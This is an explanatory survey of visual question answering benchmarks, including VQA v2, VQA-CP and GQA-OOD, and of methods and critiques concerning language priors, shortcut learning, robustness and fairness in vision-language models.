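# Visual question answering as a test of robustness and fairness in vision-language models

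## The task, and why it exposes shortcuts

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question in ordinary language about a given image. For example, given a photograph of a street and the question "What colour is the bus?", a program has to answer "red". Such programs can help blind people identify what a camera is pointing at, or search unlabelled photo collections. VQA became a standard research problem after *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced about 614,000 questions about photographs, each with ten human answers.

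Researchers have since also used the task to test how a model arrives at its answers. Asked the color of a bus, one model may answer "red" because the bus in the picture is red, and another because most buses in its training pictures were red. Both models score the same until the test includes buses of other colors, when the second model starts to make mistakes. The people who get its wrong answers are those whose buses were missing from the training pictures.

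A VQA system is a function f that takes an image V and a question Q and returns an answer A, written f(V, Q) = A. From 2015 to 2018 that function was usually a classifier. Teney and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describe the standard form, in which the model scores every entry on a fixed list of a thousand or more candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score. In the best of the 2015 models, an image-recognition network turned the picture into 4,096 numbers, and a second network read the question word by word and turned it into another list of numbers. The model brought the two lists to the same length, multiplied them entry by entry, and used the result to assign a probability to each of the 1,000 most frequent answers in the training data. Those covered 82.67% of all the answers people had given, and the model could not give any others.

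Today's systems are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) breaks them into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) describes a model whose encoder converts the image into a grid of features. A small network called a merger compresses each two-by-two block into one "visual token", a vector of the size that the language model uses for pieces of words. The language model reads the visual tokens along with the question and writes its answer one token at a time. Some current models, including Google's Gemma 4 12B, have no separate encoder and pass patches of raw pixels to the language model through a thin layer (Ge, Li and Qiu, *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, 2026).

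*Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the older type of model discriminative and the newer type generative. A discriminative model picks the answer with the highest probability given V and Q. A generative model computes the probability of the next token given V, Q and the tokens it has already written. The change matters because a classifier of 2016 could learn what to expect about buses only from its VQA training questions, while a large language model has already learned such expectations from an enormous body of text before it processes any image.

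### Scoring an answer

Ten people answer each question in the 2015 dataset, and they often disagree. Agrawal, Lu and their co-authors therefore give partial credit. If n of the ten annotators gave the same answer as the system, then

accuracy = min(n / 3, 1).

Suppose the question is "What colour is the wall?", and six annotators wrote "white", two "off-white", one "tan" and one "beige". A system that answers "white" gets full marks, since three matches are enough. "Off-white" gets 2/3, "tan" gets 1/3 and "grey" gets 0. Published scores average this calculation over ten runs, each leaving out a different annotator, which gives "off-white" 0.6 and "tan" 0.3. The averaging makes machine scores comparable with those of a human annotator, whose answer can be compared only with the other nine. The scoring program puts all answers in lower case, turns number words into digits and strips punctuation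 and articles, then counts only exact matches.

### The first dataset and its guessable answers

The crowd workers who wrote the questions were told to stump a "smart robot" and to ask only things that a person would need the image to answer. Even so, some of their questions can be answered correctly from the wording alone. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin "How many". A program that answers "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a", without using the image or the rest of the question, scores 87%. This is partly because the workers could see the picture as they wrote, so they rarely asked about objects that weren't in it, such as a clock tower in a photograph without one.

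Blind models, which get the question without the image, still scored between 48% and 50% in 2015. People scored 40.8% without the image and 83.3% with it. I doubt that better common sense explains why the models outscored people when neither had the image.

More likely, the networks had learned patterns specific to this dataset, including which of several equivalent words its annotators prefer. This is clearer on "How many" questions, where one simple network scored 43.8% without the image and 40.3% with it, while people with the image scored 86.3%.

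Goyal and colleagues built the VQA v2 dataset to make guessing less successful. They aimed to pair each question with two similar images that have different answers. To find the second image, they showed a worker the question, its original answer and the 24 photographs most similar to the first image, as measured by features from an image-recognition network. The worker picked a photograph for which the question still made sense but the original answer was wrong, and ten new annotators then answered the question for that photograph. For 22% of the questions, none of the 24 photographs was suitable, sometimes because the image needed was rare, such as one of a banana that is not yellow. For about 9%, the new annotators' majority answer was the same as the original.

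A dataset needs to balance the answers to each question. It could contain as many "yes" as "no" answers and they would still be easy to guess if the answer to "Is there a clock" were always "yes" and the answer to "Is the man standing" were always "no". Balancing has to make P(A | Q), the distribution of answers given the question, less predictable. Evening out only P(A), the overall distribution of answers, doesn't stop a model from guessing the answer from the question.

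Goyal and colleagues then trained a question-only network and a version of the same design that also receives the image.

| Training data and test data | Question only (%) | Question and image (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1, tested on v1 | 48.21 | 54.40 | 6.19 |
| v1, tested on v2 | 41.40 | 47.56 | 6.16 |
| v2 cut to about the size of v1, tested on v2 | 41.47 | 49.23 | 7.76 |
| All of v2, tested on v2 | 43.01 | 51.62 | 8.61 |

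On v1, the blind network scores 48.2% and the network with the image scores 54.4%, so the text alone yields almost nine tenths of the score. On v2, the figures are 43.0% and 51.6%. The middle rows show that moving the test to v2 lowers both networks' scores by about seven points without changing the gap between them. Training on the paired images widens the gap, even with no more data than before, which suggests that the pairs pushed the network towards using the image.

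Because the images come in pairs, we can count how often a model gives the same answer to both. Another model of the period did so for 59.9% of pairs when trained on v1. Training on v2 lowered this only to 49.4%, and the model then answered correctly for both images in only 17.7% of pairs.

*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) points out that the training and test portions of v2 still have similar answer frequencies, so a model can use any imbalance left in the training data to guess test answers. No pairing removes this weakness. The paper's remedy, VQA-CP, gives the two portions different common answers.

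### Shortcuts, language priors and grounding

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution without doing the intended task, and fails when the distribution changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) popularised the term and illustrates it with a toy experiment. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved around, because it had been classifying them by position. People who look at the training images assume that shape is what matters, but nothing in the images favoured shape over position.

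Models also learn shortcuts outside the laboratory. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more of it than others.

The best-known source of shortcuts in VQA is the language prior, the distribution of answers given the question alone. Using a prior is reasonable when the image is unclear. Most bananas are yellow, so a person can sensibly guess that a banana in a dim photograph is yellow. The prior becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of an image that shows the answer.

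The opposite of such a shortcut is grounding, which means that the answer depends on the relevant content of the image. A model that answers "tennis" because the picture contains a lot of green is using the image, but not the part that bears on the question. A single correct answer doesn't establish grounding, because "yellow" is correct for a yellow banana however the model arrived at it. A blind model's score doesn't establish whether another model is grounded either, because it measures how well answers can be guessed from the text alone, and a model that has the image may reach the same answers by using it.

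### What can shift

Shortcuts show up under a distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is given later. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. For VQA, it helps to distinguish four kinds of shift.

The images may change, as when a model trained on sharp holiday photographs is given blurred pictures of a dark kitchen. The questions may change, as when users ask the same things in Hindi instead of English. The answers to the same question may also change. For example, the answer to "What colour is the bus?" is usually "red" in London and "yellow" outside an American school. Finally, the mix of user groups may change, as when an app whose first users were mostly European gains most of its new ones in West Africa.

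*Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two changes on four versions of LLaVA, an open VLM, using less familiar images, questions machine-translated into languages such as Arabic and Greek, and combinations of both. Answer quality fell as the inputs moved further from the familiar data, and it fell most when images and questions shifted together.

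Whether the third change shifts anything important depends on what the model uses. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the term "concept shift" only for a change in p(y | x), the relation between input and correct output. If the input is the question alone, the move from London to the American school is a concept shift, because the same words now call for a different answer. If the input is the image and the question together, there is no concept shift, because the correct answer for a red bus is still "red". A grounded model can therefore keep its accuracy through this change, while a model that relies on the prior cannot, which makes changing the usual answers a direct test for language priors.

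For the fourth change, *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) treats the data as a mixture of groups, each with a fixed distribution and a weight. In what it calls a subpopulation shift, only the weights change. Its example is a model that classifies land use from satellite images, with an accuracy of 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. If nine tenths of the test images came from the Americas and the rest from Africa, the average would be about 53%, which would hide the low accuracy in Africa. *WILDS* therefore reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, which is 32.8% in this example.

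Worst-group accuracy has its own drawbacks. With many small groups, one of them will look bad by chance. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets and found that improving worst-group accuracy can make other important measures worse.

### Robustness and two kinds of fairness

A model is robust to a shift if it keeps its accuracy when the shift occurs. Robustness is usually measured as the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. This difference has to be read alongside the accuracy itself, because a model that scores 30% on both shows no drop but is still too inaccurate to be useful. Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models*, note that VQA researchers use "robustness" for many kinds of tests, including new answer frequencies, reworded questions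 and edited images. In research on adversarial attacks, the word instead means resistance to inputs deliberately designed to cause errors.

The word "robust" therefore means little unless one names the shift. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand corrupted images but not a change of dataset, and a training method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite photographs.

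Fairness also has two meanings in this literature. One is equal accuracy across groups, so the system should identify a stove as reliably in a home in Burundi as in one in Sweden. The other is equal treatment of the people shown. If two photographs differ only in a person's apparent sex or skin colour, and the question concerns neither, the answer should be the same.

A model can satisfy either one and fail the other. It might recognise stoves equally well everywhere and still label a man in scrubs a doctor and a woman in the same scrubs a nurse. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this, because the photograph does not show which of them is a doctor. Another model might ignore faces when it names a profession but fail to recognise stoves in poor households because its training pictures contained few such stoves.

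Robustness guarantees neither kind of fairness. A model may keep its accuracy through every change of lighting and wording while remaining twenty points less accurate for one group than for another. Conversely, a model that is equally accurate for all groups may get worse for all of them when the images are darker. Equal accuracy does bring one kind of robustness, because changing the mix of groups then cannot change the average, provided that the data within each group stay the same.

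### Why the task makes a good test, and where it falls short

VQA is useful as a test partly because a program can check the answer to a question like "How many bikes are there?" A free-form description of a photograph can be good in many ways, and automatic scores for descriptions agree poorly with human judgment.

The larger advantage is that experimenters can change the image, the question or the answer while holding the others fixed. Removing the image shows how accurately a model can answer from the text alone. Changing the image so that the correct answer changes tests whether the model's answer changes too. In *Yin and Yang*, Zhang and colleagues (2015) did this with clip-art scenes, before anyone could do it convincingly with photographs. They gave people a scene and a yes/no question and had them make small edits until the answer flipped. When experimenters reword the question but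 keep its meaning, any change in the model's answer is a fault. They can also leave every example unchanged but re-sort them so that the usual answers in training are no longer the usual answers in the test.

Removing the image is still an informative test for current designs. Ge and colleagues replaced the image with a plain grey one and measured how much worse a model then predicted the accompanying text. They trained small models without an image encoder, and on pictures of documents the prediction error fell from 2.35 to 1.52 units during training. Greying out the image never raised the error by more than 0.11, so nearly all of the improvement came from guessing text better. The result applies to models of up to about a billion parameters early in their training. Large released models without an encoder, including Gemma 4 12B, made far more use of the arrangement of the same kind of image.

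The task's limits come mostly from its answers, because many questions have several good ones. Ma and colleagues show a question from the first dataset to which ten annotators gave five different answers: "No", "Off duty", "Going", "Coming" and "Going to garage". Exact matching treats "happy" and "joyful" as different, but comparing answers by word similarity would tend to treat "left" and "right" as alike. This is why even people who can see the image score only 83.3%. They score 21.5% on questions that begin with "why", which reflects the scoring rule more than their ability to answer.

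In the 2015 data 89% of the answers are a single word, which makes automatic scoring workable. But a modern VLM that writes "The bus is red" would fail an exact match with "red", so experimenters must either demand one-word answers or have a second model judge the reply, as Oh and colleagues did with GPT-4, in which case the judge's errors enter the result. The scoring rule also gives no credit for saying that the evidence does not settle the question, unless some of the annotators said so too. It therefore rewards guessing on questions such as "Does this person have 20/20 vision?", one of the original questions, where a photograph supports a guess at best.

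## VQA-CP: different usual answers in training and test

VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors) rearranges the earlier VQA data so that the most common training answer to a type of question is usually wrong in the test. Agrawal and colleagues made v1 from the first VQA dataset and v2 from its paired-image successor. In v2, for example, the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training portion and "baseball" in the test portion. Both portions use the same kind of images, so only the answers shift.

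For several years, VQA-CP was the standard test of reliance on language priors. Dozens of methods improved scores, but later work showed that many of the gains had little to do with using the image.

### Splitting the questions

Agrawal and colleagues pooled the training and validation questions of the existing dataset, because the answers to its official test questions are not public. They then grouped questions that share both their opening words, from a list of 65 openings, and their correct answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group only if the dog and the plate are the same color.

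Each group goes entirely to training or test. The procedure goes through the groups in turn, assigning each to test unless it is already in training. It also keeps a list of words that occur in the test groups but not yet in any training group. It picks the unassigned group that contains most of these words and assigns it to training. Once the test set holds about a third of the data, all remaining groups go to training.

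A toy dataset of 150 questions, with two question openings and three colours, shows the effect. Words like "what" and "the" are not counted.

| Step | Opening | Answer | Questions | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What color is the | red | 30 | test |
| 2 | What color are the | red | 15 | training, to cover "red" |
| 3 | What color is the | blue | 20 | test |
| 4 | What color are the | blue | 10 | training, to cover "blue" |
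| 5 | What color is the | white | 45 | training, left over |
| 5 | What color are the | white | 30 | training, left over |

In training, every question that begins "What color is the" now has the answer "white". A model that learns to say "white" after those words gets all 45 of these questions right but all 50 test questions wrong. It could have answered all 50 if it had learned what red and blue look like from questions about red shoes and blue curtains.

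The real split is similar but less tidy. In VQA-CP v2, "white" and "black" are common training answers to "What color" questions, while "red" is the most frequent test answer. The dataset has about 438,000 training questions and 220,000 test questions. Unfamiliar vocabulary explains little of a low score, because 99% of the words in the test questions (excluding words like "is" and "the") also occur in the training questions, and the 1,000 most frequent training answers cover 95.7% of the test answers.

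### How far the scores fell

Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model on the ordinary v2 data, then did the same on VQA-CP v2.

| Model | VQA v2 (%) | VQA-CP v2 (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular training answer for the opening | 32.1 | 8.8 | 23.3 |
| Question-only network | 43.0 | 16.0 | 27.1 |
| Similar network with the image | 51.6 | 19.7 | 31.9 |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6 | 27.5 | 24.2 |
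| Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) | 52.0 | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling (MCB) | 59.7 | 36.3 | 23.4 |

The first row scores 8.8% on VQA-CP because annotators disagree and their minority answers earn partial credit. Without that credit the score would be zero, since no opening has the same correct answer in both portions.

SAN, which weighs the parts of an image by their relevance to the question, lost more than half its score. MCB, the winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge, lost 23 points. On yes/no questions, SAN fell from 68.9% to 38.4% and MCB from 77.9% to 41.0%. Both did worse than random guessing, which would score about 50%, because they kept giving the answers that had been usual in training. MCB's score fell much less on questions labeled "other", whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers. It went from 51.8% to 40.6%, so MCB must have been relying substantially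 on the image for these questions.

The ranking also changed. Neural Module Networks, which assemble a network from small parts according to the grammar of the question, trail SAN by 0.4 points on v2 but beat it by 2.5 points on VQA-CP. SAN's lead on v2 was tiny, but it illustrates how an ordinary test can favour the model that relies more on priors.

The falls in accuracy measure that reliance only imperfectly, because the two columns use different test questions and a grounded model might also lose some accuracy when it has seen fewer red objects in training.

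### GVQA: separate networks for looking and answering

Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a model, Grounded Visual Question Answering (GVQA). They observed that a question contains two kinds of information. "What color is the plate?" indicates what to look for, a plate, and what kind of answer is acceptable, a colour. An ordinary model learns both from the same examples and may link the question's words directly to an answer such as "white". GVQA uses separate networks for the two.

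Suppose the question is "What color is the dog?" One network receives the image and the question without its opening words, which leaves only "dog". It locates the relevant part of the image and scores about 2,000 concepts, such as "black", "dog" and "furry". Since it never receives "What color is the", it cannot learn which answer usually follows those words. A second network receives the whole question but no image, and predicts which of 50 clusters of answers contains the right one, which here should be the colours. A final network combines the two results and returns "black", the recognised concept that is also a colour.

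GVQA handles yes/no questions differently. To answer "Is the cone green?", it uses a grammatical rule to extract "green" and a network to check whether green is among the concepts it recognised in the image.

GVQA builds on SAN and raised its score on VQA-CP v2 from 25.0% to 31.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 38.4% to 58.0%. On "other" questions, it rose from 21.7% to 22.1%. Over four more splits of v2, GVQA's advantage over SAN averaged 7.1 points, so it was not specific to one split. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the grammatical rule with a network that learns from the full question, GVQA's score on v1 dropped from 39.2% to 27.3%, about the level of SAN.

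The design has drawbacks. GVQA scored 48.2% on the ordinary v2 data, compared with 52.0% for SAN, and it scored lower than MCB on VQA-CP v2, even though MCB has no protection against priors. However, GVQA's errors are easier to trace, because a developer can see which concepts it recognised and what kind of answer it predicted.

### Training with a question-only branch

Other researchers kept existing models and changed how they trained them. They all added a question-only branch, a small network that learns to answer without the image, and used it to steer the main model away from the usual answers in training. They mostly tested this on UpDn, a 2018 model that receives an image as a list of detected objects and weighs them by relevance to the question. With its original training method, UpDn scores about 63% on VQA v2 and 39% to 40% on VQA-CP v2.

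Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, set the branch against the main model. The main model's question encoder turns the question into a list of numbers, and the branch tries to answer from those numbers alone. Training adjusts the encoder so that the branch fails while the main model still succeeds. The main model and the encoder try to lower

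L_main − λ_Q · L_branch − λ_H · (H_branch − H_main),

where L_main and L_branch are the prediction errors of the main model and the branch. H is entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many answers and low when it is confident. The last term, which affects only the encoder, favours encodings that leave the branch unsure and the main model, which also has the image, confident. The weights λ_Q and λ_H set the strength of the two terms. If λ_Q is too high, the encoder removes even the information that "What color" calls for a colour.

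The method raised SAN's overall accuracy from 25.0% to 33.3%. UpDn gained only 1.4 points overall. Its accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 42.3% to 65.5%, but its accuracy on "other" questions fell from 46.1% to 35.5%.

Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, used the branch to change how much the main model learns from each example. During training, the branch produces a mask m(Q), with one number for each candidate answer. A sigmoid function σ squeezes these numbers to between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the main model's scores by them:

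masked scores = f(V, Q) ⊙ σ(m(Q)),

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Suppose the question is "What color is the banana?" and the mask is high for "yellow". If the banana is yellow, the mask raises the probability of the right answer from 0.80 to 0.94. The loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, falls from 0.22 to 0.06, so the model learns little from an example that it could have guessed. If the banana is green, the mask favours the wrong answer, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the model learns more. After training, the branch is discarded.

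RUBi raised the accuracy of the team's own baseline model from 38.5% to 47.1% without lowering its accuracy on "other" questions. With UpDn the gain was smaller, from 39.7% to 44.2%, and accuracy on "other" questions fell by more than six points. Cadene and colleagues also compared the image regions that each model weighted most with the regions that people had marked as relevant. Although overall accuracy rose, the correlation barely changed, from 0.431 to 0.443 for their own model and from 0.449 to 0.446 for UpDn.

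The most successful of these early methods came from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first trained a model that receives only the opening of the question and gives a probability b to each answer. They then trained the main model, with probabilities p, as half of a team whose joint prediction is

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b).

Softmax turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1. With g(x) = 1, the formula is the same as multiplying p by b and rescaling. When the prior gives the right answer, the joint prediction is good whatever the main model predicts, so training does little to push the main model to learn the prior. At test time, the main model is used without the prior.

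Fixing g(x) at 1 raised the score only slightly, from 39.2% for plain UpDn to 39.9%. In Learned-Mixin, which scored 48.7%, the main model learns g(x) for each example, and this value sets how much weight the prior gets. It was 5.61 for "How many animals?", where the answer was the usual "2", and 0.17 for "How many birds?", where the answer was 17.

Learned-Mixin has a loophole. The main model can absorb the prior into p after all and set g(x) to nearly zero. Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss,

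R = w · H(softmax(g(x) · log b)),

where w is the strength of the penalty. The entropy H is highest when g(x) is zero, because the prior's contribution is then the same for every answer. Lowering H forces the team to use the prior, and leaves the main model to learn the rest. With this term, which gives the method the name Learned-Mixin +H, the score reached 52.1%. Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by its results on the test set, and described this as an important caveat.

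### Useful cues and random ones

Another group of methods aimed to make models rely on the relevant parts of an image. The best known were HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), by Selvaraju and colleagues, and SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), by Wu and Mooney, both from 2019. Both measure an answer's sensitivity to an image region, meaning how much the answer's probability would change if the region's features changed slightly. HINT penalises a model when its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from a ranking based on human attention. SCR penalises a model when the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one, or when a wrong answer is more sensitive than the correct answer to the region that most affects the correct answer.

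Both improved UpDn by eight to ten points on VQA-CP v2, apparently because they made the model focus on the relevant image regions. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested this explanation in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. In some runs they inverted the human importance scores, so that training directed the model to irrelevant regions, and in others they replaced the scores with random numbers.

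| Guidance during training | HINT (%) | SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human cues | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, new in every pass over the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

Plain UpDn scored 40.1%, so bad guidance produced the whole gain. The variants were also right or wrong together on about nine in ten questions.

Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to forgetting. UpDn's training accuracy fell from 84.0% to 73.9% after HINT and to 75.9% after SCR. On VQA-CP, anything that weakens the training prior tends to help, because the prior favors the wrong answers at test time. To test this explanation, they added a loss term that uses no information about images and pushes the score of every answer, including the correct one, towards zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%.

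Models trained with the human cues based their correct answers on relevant regions more often than the other variants did. But this was still true of only 30% of correct answers for HINT and 20% for SCR, and the models were no more accurate than the other variants.

### A high score without looking

In the same year, *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* extended the criticism to almost every method built for VQA-CP. Teney and colleagues noticed that, for a given question opening, the answer frequencies in training and test are roughly the inverse of each other. They wrote a program that ignores the image and uses only the question's opening. It counts how often each answer follows that opening in training, drops the very rare answers, and picks one of the rest at random, with probability inversely proportional to its count.

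Suppose 90% of the training answers to questions with a given opening are "no" and 10% are "yes". The inverse weights are 1/0.9 for "no" and 1/0.1 for "yes", so the program says "yes" nine times out of ten. If the test has nine "yes" answers for every "no", the program is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). On the real test, the program scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, better than any published method in the comparison.

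| Method, on VQA-CP v2 | All (%) | Yes/no (%) | Number (%) | Other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.7 | 42.3 | 11.9 | 46.1 |
| UpDn with adversarial branch and entropy term | 41.2 | 65.5 | 15.5 | 35.5 |
| UpDn with RUBi | 44.2 | 67.1 | 17.5 | 39.6 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin | 48.8 | 72.8 | 14.6 | 45.6 |
| UpDn with Learned-Mixin +H | 52.0 | 72.6 | 31.1 | 47.0 |
| Random answers from inverted frequencies | 31.8 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.02 |

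The program does very poorly on "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work. That column is therefore the most informative, and in it even the best published remedy beat plain UpDn by less than a point.

Teney and colleagues found three faults in how researchers used the dataset. The first was that methods relied on knowing how the split had been made. Anyone who knows that the usual answers change can design a method that avoids the usual training answers. For example, ruling out whichever answer a trained UpDn model ranks first nearly doubles its yes/no accuracy on the test set, from 43.0% to 82.4%. Such methods would fail, or need reworking, if the shift came from somewhere else, such as the images.

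The second was tuning on the test set. VQA-CP has no validation set, so most researchers used test scores to choose their settings and decide when to stop training. An out-of-distribution test is supposed to measure how a method performs when the answer frequencies are unknown. Tuning on the test set reveals those frequencies, and a method can end up inverting the training frequencies even if nobody intended it.

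The third fault was in how researchers checked that a method still worked on familiar data. They usually trained a second copy on VQA v2 and reported its score there. This hid the damage, because the answers in v2 are much more balanced, so a method that works by avoiding frequent answers does less harm. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a simple method of their own, which trains UpDn to give the correct answer a low score when the question comes with a random image. At one setting, it raised the VQA-CP test score from 38.8% to 55.4%, above every published result in their comparison. The second copy lost only 2.7 points on v2, but the model that achieved the 55.4% lost 10.5 points on questions held out from its own training data.

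They called the episode an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They wanted to keep VQA-CP, but advised researchers to hold out 8,000 training questions and test the same model on those and on the shifted test. They also recommended concentrating on "other" questions, tuning baselines as carefully as new methods, and averaging small gains over several runs. On "other" questions, a weaker setting of their random-image method seemed to bring a modest real improvement, from 44.0% to 46.0%, while accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 2.3 points. They asked for future datasets to include several kinds and degrees of shift, since VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening and its answer. Later benchmarks met this request by including several shortcuts.

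### Was the test fair to grounding methods?

Methods that teach a model where to look seemed unpromising after the random-cue result, but Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that they were never tested fairly. The models receive only the features that an object detector extracts from the photograph, and the detector makes mistakes. If it mistakes a cow for a horse, training a model to attend to that region teaches it to answer "cow" from features that describe a horse.

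They measured how common this is in GQA, a dataset whose annotations list the objects in each image. Only 30% of the training questions they used came with features that contained everything needed to answer them. The usual way of choosing which regions to emphasise added to the problem. It uses only location, and more than half of the objects it marked as relevant were irrelevant.

Reich and Schultz corrected the training features by adding missing objects and fixing wrong names, and marked an object as relevant only if both its content and its position matched. They tested on GQA-CP-large, which applies the changing-priors idea to GQA, and looked separately at test questions whose features were complete. On those questions with shifted answers, the grounding method VisFIS improved UpDn by 1.7 points with the usual features and by 6.3 points, from 62.5% to 68.8%, with the corrected features.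 HINT lowered accuracy by about a point with the usual features but raised it by 1.6 points with the corrected ones.

These results make forgetting a less likely explanation, at least for VisFIS. Its gain was 2.4 points larger when the cues matched in content than when they matched only in location, and better cues should not matter if any disturbance of training works equally well. The difference was under a point for HINT and SCR. The corrections also depend on detailed annotations that ordinary images lack. When Reich and Schultz tried them on VQA-HAT-CP, a small dataset built from the original VQA questions, they found no consistent benefit. Their reply shows that grounding methods can work when the features are good, but it doesn't validate the gains reported on VQA-CP.

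*On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024), a second paper by the same pair, makes those gains even harder to interpret. It tested whether answers to about 15,000 VQA-CP v2 test questions depended on the parts of the image that people had marked as relevant. UpDn answered 14.2% of the questions correctly with good grounding and 36.2% correctly with bad grounding, so about seven in ten of its correct answers did not depend on the marked regions as they should. The human markings are imperfect, and a model can sometimes find the answer elsewhere in the image, but the errors in the markings would have to be very large to reverse this result.

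### VQA-CP in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use VQA-CP, mostly to compare ways of training small classification models of the older type. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (September 2025) describes its two versions as the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA models, and tests its method on both. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, a survey from October 2025, calls VQA-CP a controlled testbed and treats a drop in score as a direct measure of shortcut learning. Given the work of 2020, a drop is better evidence that a model relies on shortcuts than a recovery is that it has stopped relying on them.

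Recent gains still come mostly from yes/no and number questions. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias*, raise UpDn from 39.8% to 61.9% on VQA-CP v2. Their yes/no score is 89.2% and their number score 52.6%, only six and three points above the program that draws answers from inverted frequencies. On "other" questions, accuracy rises 4.4 points, from 45.8% to 50.2%, which is more than the early remedies achieved but only a fifth of the overall gain. For one of the weights in their loss, they use the value that scored highest on VQA-CP among the seven they list. They measure in-distribution accuracy on VQA v2 instead of on held-out VQA-CP questions. They report that it falls from 63.5% to 58.1%, and point out that many papers omit this figure.

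Their paper also uses the dataset for diagnosis, which may now be its better use. They found that UpDn represents the number of objects by the strength of a particular feature, which should rise steadily from "1" to "5". After training on VQA-CP v2, where "2" is far more frequent than "1", the feature is too strong for "2" and its strength no longer follows the order of the counts. The distortion comes from the image side of the model, which helps explain why methods aimed only at the language prior improved counting so little.

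Zhao and Jiang leave large pretrained models out of their debiasing experiments because, they argue, massive training data reduces the imbalance. A more basic obstacle is that VQA-CP works only if the experimenter controls what the model has learned about the usual answers. Nobody can do that for a VLM already trained on huge collections of text and images, possibly including the VQA v2 questions from which the test is made. Work on current VLMs therefore mentions VQA-CP mainly as a predecessor. *VTK-Bench* (November 2026), a test of language priors, cites it that way, alongside newer benchmarks that test for priors without retraining the model. One of these, VLind-Bench, first checks that the model has the relevant common-sense knowledge and can perceive what is in the image, so that a wrong answer is easier to attribute to the prior.

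## GQA-OOD, VQA-CE and VQA-VS: rare answers and shortcuts that use the image

VQA-CP changes only the link between a question's opening words and its answer, so a model can do well on it and still rely on other patterns in the training data. If most training photographs of rackets show tennis, a model can learn to answer "tennis" whenever the question mentions a sport and the image contains a racket. This shortcut uses the image, so testing a blind model, which sees only the question, cannot reveal it.

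Three benchmarks from 2020 to 2022 test for a wider range of shortcuts. They keep the natural imbalance of the data instead of deliberately skewing the training answers, and they select test questions on which shortcuts learned from that imbalance are likely to fail. Researchers can then score the same trained model on ordinary and unusual questions, as Teney and colleagues had recommended.

### GQA-OOD: separate scores for common and rare answers

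*Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD, which is built from GQA, a dataset of questions generated by a program from detailed annotations of photographs. GQA groups its questions by type and subject. Questions about the colour of roses are in a different group from questions about the colour of violets, so the answer "red" can be common for roses and rare for violets.

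The training data stay as they are. To choose the test questions, Kervadec and colleagues first measure how uneven the answers in each group are, using the normalised entropy

ē = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log d,

where pᵢ is the share of questions with answer i and d is the number of different answers. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and close to 0 if one of them dominates. They keep groups with a value below 0.9. Within these groups, an answer belongs to the "tail" if its count is at most 1.2 times the average count per answer. All other answers form the "head".

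Suppose a group has 100 questions about roses, of which 70 have the answer "red", 15 "white", 10 "yellow" and 5 "blue". Then ē is 0.66, so the group stays in the benchmark. The average count per answer is 25, so the limit is 30. "Red" is in the head, and the other three colours are in the tail.

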